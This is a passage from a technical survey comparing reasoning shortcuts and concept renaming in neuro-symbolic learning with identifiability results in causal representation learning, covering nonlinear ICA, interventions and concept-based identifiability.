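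Learning the rule also allows more maps that merge digits. In one task, a single network reads two digits from 0 to 3, and the label is the parity of their sum. If the rule is fixed, 32 value maps fit, of which eight are one-to-one. If the model learns the rule, 84 value maps fit together with some rule. These are the 24 one-to-one maps, which now count as intended, and 60 that merge digits of the same parity. For this task, Bortolotti and colleagues report 63 shortcuts with the rule fixed and about 111,000 with the rule learned, including maps that swap the two positions. Most of the 111,000 differ only in entries of the learned rule that no input reaches, and about 120 remain if those differences are ignored.

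A learned rule can also fit the training data but fail on the kinds of input the data leaves out. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck network on the parity task without any pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one. Its label F1 score was 0.99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. This failure is explained by a simple solution in which the network reduces each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and learns to subtract. Subtraction gives the right answer for the other three kinds of pair, but even minus odd gives −1 instead of 1. Labelling all the concepts raised the score on the missing pairs to only 0.40, while labelling the concepts and also training the rule on correct examples raised it to 0.97.

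When the rules are fixed, Bortolotti and colleagues count only the identity as intended, but their own definition is more lenient. If both bits of an XOR are flipped, the rule that undoes the flip is XOR itself, so the flip and the fixed rule together satisfy both equations in the definition. For an unrestricted extractor, all four symmetries of XOR satisfy them. So 12 of the 16 optimal maps are shortcuts by the definition, and 15 are shortcuts by the count for fixed rules.

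Swapping pedestrians with red lights also satisfies the definition under the original driving rule. The definition is therefore too weak for a knowledge base whose symbols already have names that people will rely on, though it suits concepts that have no names yet.

### Whether the names matter

When only predictions on a single task matter, concept names can reasonably be treated as a convention. Xu describes two shortcuts that differ by an automorphism as "the same failure wearing two labels", which training or evaluation can treat as one. But in the four-output example from *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, the automorphisms that connect the seven shortcuts also connect them to the intended mapping, so treating all connected mappings as one would make the correct solution equivalent to the failures.

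A network that flips both bits still determines correctly whether they are equal, so Xu goes too far in also writing that a wrong concept spoils everything that depends on it.

Correcting a concept can cause an error even when the shortcut is harmless for the task. Suppose two images show a 0 and a 1, and the flipped network outputs 1 and 0. The XOR is 1, which is right. If a person notices that the first image shows a 0 and corrects that concept, the rule receives (0, 0) and outputs 0, which is wrong. In the driving example, an extractor that swaps red lights and pedestrians detects a red light when there is only a pedestrian, and the car stops. If an operator sees no red light and removes that detection, the rule receives neither concept and the car drives on.

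The two views disagree about which uses to include in the test. An explanation that lists every concept is a task whose label is the concept vector, and only the identity map leaves this label unchanged. Concept names are therefore irrelevant only if nothing except the trained rules reads or edits the concepts. This condition is a poor fit for neuro-symbolic systems, since a main reason to build them is that people can read and reuse the concepts.

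Some readers of an explanation don't need to know whether the vehicle stopped for a pedestrian or a red light. If an extractor reports "red light" for both, the developer can rename that output "hazard". The explanation "stopped because of a hazard" is then true, and the ambulance's developer can see from the new name that the concept does not distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

### Renaming after training

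To rename concepts, a developer annotates some images and compares the annotations with the network's output. Bortolotti and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They compute the correlation between every true concept value and every learned one on annotated test data.
2. They use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, which avoids trying all 3,628,800 matchings of ten digits.
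3. They rename the values accordingly. For a learned rule, they apply the same renaming to its inputs before testing it.

Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that this works only if the extractor has already learned the concepts up to reordering and renaming, which is unlikely to happen by chance. For digit images, it works even if the network consistently classifies 4s as 8s, as long as it doesn't put two digits in the same class.

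In the parity experiments, renaming recovered little after merging. Two models that learned logical rules used only two of the ten digit names, so a one-to-one matching could get at most two digits right. Their digit accuracies after matching were 20% and 22%. Adding contrastive learning, which trains the network to give the same concepts to altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images, reduced merging but did not raise the concept F1 score.

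Using every name is not enough either. On the parity task, a self-explainable neural network, which also learns to reconstruct its input, used almost all ten names, but its digit accuracy after matching was only 53%. Matching would have recovered every digit if the network had consistently given each one its own name. It must therefore have given different names to images of the same digit, an error that renaming cannot fix.

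If the network is consistent and one-to-one, nine labelled images, one for each of nine digits, are enough to rename all ten. An image of the tenth digit checks the one-to-one assumption, because a repeated name would show that the network merges two digits. Inconsistent readings require more labels. If the network gives each digit its usual name 90% of the time, with independent errors, one labelled image per digit gives a 35% chance of seeing the usual name for all ten. A majority vote over three images per digit raises the chance of getting all ten right to at least 75%, and five images raise it to at least about 92%.

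Yes-or-no concepts can need even fewer annotated images, because each image provides information about all the concepts. Two concepts can be told apart unless their yes-or-no patterns across the images are identical or exact opposites. Counting opposites as one, six images allow 32 patterns, enough for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, while five allow only 16. The six images must be well chosen, though, because some concepts are rare. According to the published counts, "no left lane" applies to at most about one frame in 100, so a developer who picks frames at random would need about 100 to expect one example.

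Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove a similar result for concepts with continuous values, such as positions and angles. They start from a network that has already learned the concepts up to their order and a separate transformation of each one, then estimate the order and the transformations from labelled examples. The number of examples that guarantees the correct order grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts. In the simplest version of their bound, at 95% confidence, going from 10 concepts to 1,000 multiplies that number by about 1.8. But each example must be labelled with the value of every concept, so the total number of annotations grows about 180-fold.

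The number of labels needed depended on how well the earlier training had separated the concepts. On synthetic data with ten concepts, Fokkema and colleagues applied the same linear method to two pre-trained networks. For one network, 20 labelled examples were enough to match every concept correctly. For the other, the method mismatched 41% of the concepts with 20 examples, 20% with 100 and 2% with 1,000.

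## Comparison with identifiability in causal representation learning

The renaming method of Fokkema and colleagues needs a network that has already separated the concepts from one another. Causal representation learning tries to produce such networks, usually without rules or concept labels. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) defines the field's task as finding high-level causal variables in low-level data such as pixels.

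Suppose hidden variables z₁, …, zₙ, such as the position of an object and the angle of a lamp, determine an image x through a *mixing function* h, so that x = h(z). Some of these variables may influence others. The learner is given only images and must infer both h and the *causal graph*, which records which variables influence which.

### Two negative results

The simplest version of the problem is *independent component analysis* (ICA), which assumes that the hidden variables are independent, so there is no graph to learn. In linear ICA, each observed value is a weighted sum of the hidden ones. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that a learner can recover non-Gaussian variables in this setting up to their order and scale. Independent Gaussian variables with equal variance have the same distribution after any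 rotation, so the data do not determine them.

Even non-Gaussian variables are not identifiable when the mixing can be any invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions, and published a journal version in 1999. The construction goes back to Darmois in 1952. It works as follows if z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1:

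1. Add the variables to get t = z₁ + z₂, and rescale t so that it is uniform. For t up to 1, the rescaled value is t²/2.
2. Among all pairs with the same t, find the share that have a smaller z₂. For t up to 1, z₂ is uniform between 0 and t, so this share is z₂/t.
3. The share is uniform whatever the value of t, so it is independent of the first new variable.

The pair (0.2, 0.6) becomes (0.32, 0.75). The new variables are independent and uniform, like the original ones, but each depends on both z₁ and z₂. With a different mixing function, they produce exactly the same images. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out, if we required only independence, we could treat any observed variable as one of the hidden components.

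*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. A method that uses only images therefore cannot distinguish the original variables from the new ones.

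Locatello and colleagues' experiments support the theorem. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, and random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also could not pick out the good models without the true values of the hidden variables, just as label accuracy cannot reveal a reasoning shortcut. However, the theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and they note that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit.

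### Assumptions that make the variables identifiable

One remedy is to observe an *auxiliary variable* u, such as the time segment of a recording, on which the distribution of the hidden variables depends. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) assumes that the n hidden variables are independent given u. Each has an exponential-family density, in which the weights on k fixed functions of the variable, called its *statistics*, depend on u.

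Apart from some regularity conditions, the theorem requires a one-to-one mixing function and nk + 1 values of u whose weights, after subtracting those for one of the values, form an invertible matrix. The data then determine the statistics up to a linear transformation. If k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, the data determine the variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. For two Gaussian variables whose means and variances both change with u, n = k = 2, so five values of u can be enough. If only the means change, the learner cannot rule out some mixtures of the variables.

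Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the proof for k = 1:

1. In each segment, the log-density of an image is a sum of terms for the hidden variables plus a term for how the mixing function stretches space. The stretching term is the same in every segment.
2. Subtracting the log-density in one reference segment removes the stretching term and leaves a weighted sum of the statistics.
3. Two models that fit the data equally well must agree on these differences. With more segments than hidden variables and enough variation in the weights, the resulting linear equations express one model's statistics in terms of the other's.
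4. Linear ICA then removes the remaining linear mixing.

Interventions can also rule out rival models. Suppose that z₂ = z₁ + e, where e is independent noise. A rival model can take z₁ and e as its hidden variables, with no causal link between them, and include the addition in its mixing function. An intervention that changes only the distribution of e does not rule out this model. A *perfect* intervention does, because it sets z₂ independently of z₁. The rival's second variable, z₂ − z₁, then depends on its first, although the model has no causal link between them.

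*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves two identifiability results for learners who do not know which variable each intervention affects. For two hidden variables, observational data plus one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, provided that the distributions with and without intervention are not fine-tuned to each other. For any number n of hidden variables, two different perfect interventions on each are enough, which makes 2n data sets, or *environments*. The theorems assume that n is known and that the mixing function is smooth and invertible. The variables are identified only up to a transformation of each one and any reordering the graph allows, and no interventional data can remove these ambiguities.

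Researchers can also restrict the mixing function. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that a function that preserves lengths and angles around every point must be a rotation or reflection followed by a shift, so linear ICA applies. This assumption is too strong to be useful because it excludes every nonlinear function. A weaker assumption is *sparsity*, which limits how many observed variables each hidden variable can influence. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives a sparsity condition for discrete hidden variables, which requires, among other things, that each hidden variable have two observed variables that depend only on it.

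*Paired views* show the same scene under different conditions, for example before and after an intervention. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that such pairs are harder to obtain than separate data sets from different environments.

Work from 2025 and 2026 combines or relaxes these assumptions. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) combines changes in distribution with sparsity, and *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) studies more general environments. Much of the theory still assumes unlimited data, and *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) acknowledges that its own results do. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) instead studies finite samples and few environments.

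### The two problems side by side

| | Causal representation learning | Neuro-symbolic learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables | usually continuous | discrete, from a known list |
| Observations | inputs, often sorted by environment | inputs with labels |
| Known in advance | assumptions about distributions, interventions or mixing | the rules from concepts to labels |
| Also to be learned | often a causal graph | nothing, if the rules are fixed |
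| Rival solutions | infinitely many functions | finitely many deterministic concept maps |
| Best possible result | each variable up to order and transformation | the intended concepts exactly |

A developer can check a single neuro-symbolic task with a solver because the number of rival concept maps is finite. In causal representation learning, the rivals cannot be listed, so researchers need a theorem that excludes them all at once.

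Causal representation learning keeps the mixing function fixed across environments while the distribution of the hidden variables changes, whereas neuro-symbolic learning with several tasks keeps the extractor fixed while the rule changes. In the neuro-symbolic setting, changing only how often concept vectors occur adds no constraint on the optimal maps, because the equation for an optimal map depends only on which vectors occur. For example, if a second batch of digit pairs contains more 3s but no new pairs, the same value maps fit.

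An intervention helps if it produces new combinations. In MNIST-EvenOdd, drawing the right digit at random, regardless of the left one, would be a perfect intervention. All 100 pairs would then occur, and the number of value maps that fit would fall from 36 to 1.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues can state how many environments are enough to identify n variables, but the number of tasks a developer needs depends on the rules. Addition alone is enough for a shared digit network, while XOR and equality together are not enough for a shared network that reads two bits.

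Causal representation learning and neuro-symbolic learning both use limits on the values that hidden variables can take. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite work that uses such limits to handle polynomial mixing functions. The graph test for sums uses the limits of 0 and 9 in a similar way.

**Per-object encoders and restricted mixing.** If each image depends only on its own digit, the mixing function has a separate part for each digit, and an encoder that reverses it can process each image separately. The developer chooses the encoder but not the mixing function, which describes how the data arise, so a per-object encoder helps only if the data have the matching structure. Pairs of digit images have this structure, but dashcam frames generally do not.

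**Relabelling.** *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual standard of success in causal representation learning as

z′ⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j)) for every j,

where z′ⱼ is a learned variable, π reorders the variables and each ψⱼ is invertible. This has the same form as the definition of intended semantics by Bortolotti and colleagues, but their version has finitely many renamings, 10! for a single digit.

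A weaker standard requires the learner to recover only groups of variables, and the variables within a group may remain mixed. The 12! renamings of whole objects in CLE4EVR meet only this standard, because they keep the objects separate but can mix colour with shape.

Fixed rules can do better than either standard because they attach names to the concepts. For example, the equation 0 + 0 = 0 forces a network to label a 0 as 0. Causal representation learning has nothing that fixes the names, since the unknown mixing function can undo any transformation of a single variable.

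### What has carried over and what has not

In both neuro-symbolic theory and causal representation learning, hidden variables generate the input and the learner has to recover them. The 2023 version of the neuro-symbolic theory even assumed an invertible function from concepts and style to inputs. Theorems in both fields assume a perfect fit and show that every model with that fit agrees with the truth, possibly up to an equivalence. Bortolotti and colleagues require each learned concept to match one true concept, and they explicitly link this requirement to work on ICA and causal representation learning.

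*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* also evaluates its method by matching learned variables to true ones to maximise their total correlation, as Bortolotti and colleagues do for concept values. By this measure, the method scored above 95% on artificial data with five hidden variables and 40 segments, while three methods without an auxiliary variable failed to recover the variables.

The identifiability theorems from causal representation learning mostly do not carry over to neuro-symbolic learning. The theorem that uses an auxiliary variable u requires the hidden variables to be independent once u is known. The label seems a natural choice for u, but it violates this condition because, for example, if two digits sum to 8, the left digit determines the right one. The proofs also rely on densities and derivatives, which are not defined for discrete variables such as digits.

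Neuro-symbolic training also leaves out much of the information that causal representation learning uses. Fitting the labels does not constrain how common each concept should be. The matrix method of Tao and colleagues is an exception because it uses these frequencies. Their rank criterion resembles the invertible-matrix condition for auxiliary variables, since both require observed information to affect the hidden values in linearly independent ways.

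In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues write that nobody has yet investigated how reasoning shortcuts relate to these two fields, though they expect many of the fields' techniques to help. They caution that paired views may encourage a network to separate concepts but do not guarantee that it will.

### Identifying only the concepts that matter

*From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz et al., 2024) gives up the goal of recovering every hidden variable and the causal graph. It defines a concept as a linear function of the hidden variables. An *atomic* concept is a single weighted sum of these variables, such as the redness of an object. Images with the same value of an atomic concept have hidden variables that lie on a hyperplane.

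The learner receives an ordinary data set and several filtered ones, each of which favours images with particular values of some concepts, such as small, dark red objects. The filtering may be noisy, and the learner does not need to know which concepts each data set selects for. The theorem in the full version, *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, has two main requirements:

- The filtered data sets must vary enough in the concepts they select and the values they favour.
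- For every two atomic concepts, some data set must select for the first without the second, and some other for the second without the first.

The second requirement resembles what the stopping rule lacks, which is a label that depends on red lights but not on pedestrians.

Under these conditions, the data determine each atomic concept up to order, scale and shift. Learning n concepts takes at least n + 2 data sets, including the ordinary one, and that many is typically enough. For five concepts among 1,000 hidden variables, that is seven data sets, whereas most earlier theorems would require about 1,000. On artificial data with two to four concepts, the learned concepts had an average correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones.

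Rajendran and colleagues also used the idea to make a 7-billion-parameter language model answer more truthfully by changing its internal activations. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best earlier variant. The new method also altered the model's output distribution more. The experiment assumes that the model already represents truthfulness as a linear concept, so it does not test the identifiability theorem.

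Digit addition shows how this guarantee differs from the neuro-symbolic one. If the hidden variables are the two digits, sorting the training pairs by their sum gives 19 data sets that all filter on the same concept, c₁ + c₂. A theorem of this kind could at best guarantee recovery of the sum, but a shared network can also recover the digits because it has to give a digit the same value in every pair.

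Fokkema and colleagues first apply causal representation learning, then use labels to match the learned variables to concepts. They offer a linear method and a more flexible one for nonlinear relationships, whose guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without limit. The flexible method fit slightly worse than a neural network that took 100 times as much computing time. This approach needs no rules, but the data must meet the assumptions of causal representation learning.
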